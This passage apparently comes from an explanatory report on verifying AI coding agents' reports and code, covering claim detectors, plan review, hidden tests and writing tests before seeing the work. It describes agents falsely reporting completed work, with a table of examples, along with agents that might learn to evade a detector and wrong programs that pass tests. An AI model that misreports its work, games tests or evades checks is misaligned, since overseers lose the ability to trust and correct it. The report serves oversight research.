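Such a report would let a reader check a claim in seconds, but Yang and colleagues have not tested whether it would change what readers do. Many readers might ignore the links, as most of Kim and colleagues' participants did. Agents might also hedge by marking everything as uncertain, and readers would then not know where to start. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who score agents' reports penalize excessive hedging as well as overstatement.

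Software can help sort the claims. Of the claims flagged by Yang and colleagues' detector, about 91% were unfaithful, compared with about 3% of those it didn't flag. This split is similar to the one between risky and routine claims in the invented example, but sharper. A reviewer could examine the flagged claims first, then a few of the others at random. Yang and colleagues tested the detector on its own, so we don't know how much it would help a reviewer. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

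Reviewing a plan takes little effort because people can correct mistakes in it before the work begins. Claude Code users' 39% rejection rate suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't show how many errors they catch. Kumar and colleagues' evidence for working in small steps is only a correlation. Even when a plan is sound, the agent can falsely report that it carried the plan out.

Checking instructions should tell people what to open. The cases below come from Yang and colleagues, and the checks are inferences from what went wrong in them.

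| What the agent reported | What was wrong | A check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A fix was already in a pull request | The pull request had merged before the fix existed | Compare the times of the merge and the fix |
| All changes to a form were in place | Separate controls on the same page still had the old text boxes | Open the page and try every control |
| A search would now show all serious findings | The page still asked for only 100 results | Run a search with more than 100 results and count them |

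The evidence that specific instructions help is encouraging but indirect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants usually fixed a defect when they evaluated a specific risk, but nobody had told them which risks to evaluate. Bo and colleagues tested a reminder to verify a model's advice, which helped with only one of two tasks and didn't explain how to verify the advice.

Developers can also write tests before they see the agent's work. A person who reads the code first may test what it does and overlook what it leaves out. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators wrote their tests after seeing the programs, and some wrong programs passed them all. Writing the tests earlier might not have helped there, because training had rewarded programs that passed simple tests. The tests also need to cover unusual cases.

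It helps to keep some tests hidden from the agent. In *AgentSWE*, hidden tests exposed serious failures in agents that had done well on the visible ones. This is good evidence for hiding tests, but none of these experiments compared tests people wrote before seeing the work with tests they wrote afterward. The main argument for writing tests first is that it should keep people from overlooking a requirement. In the billing task, someone who had turned each requirement into a test before looking at the code would probably have included a refund, because refunds were on the list.
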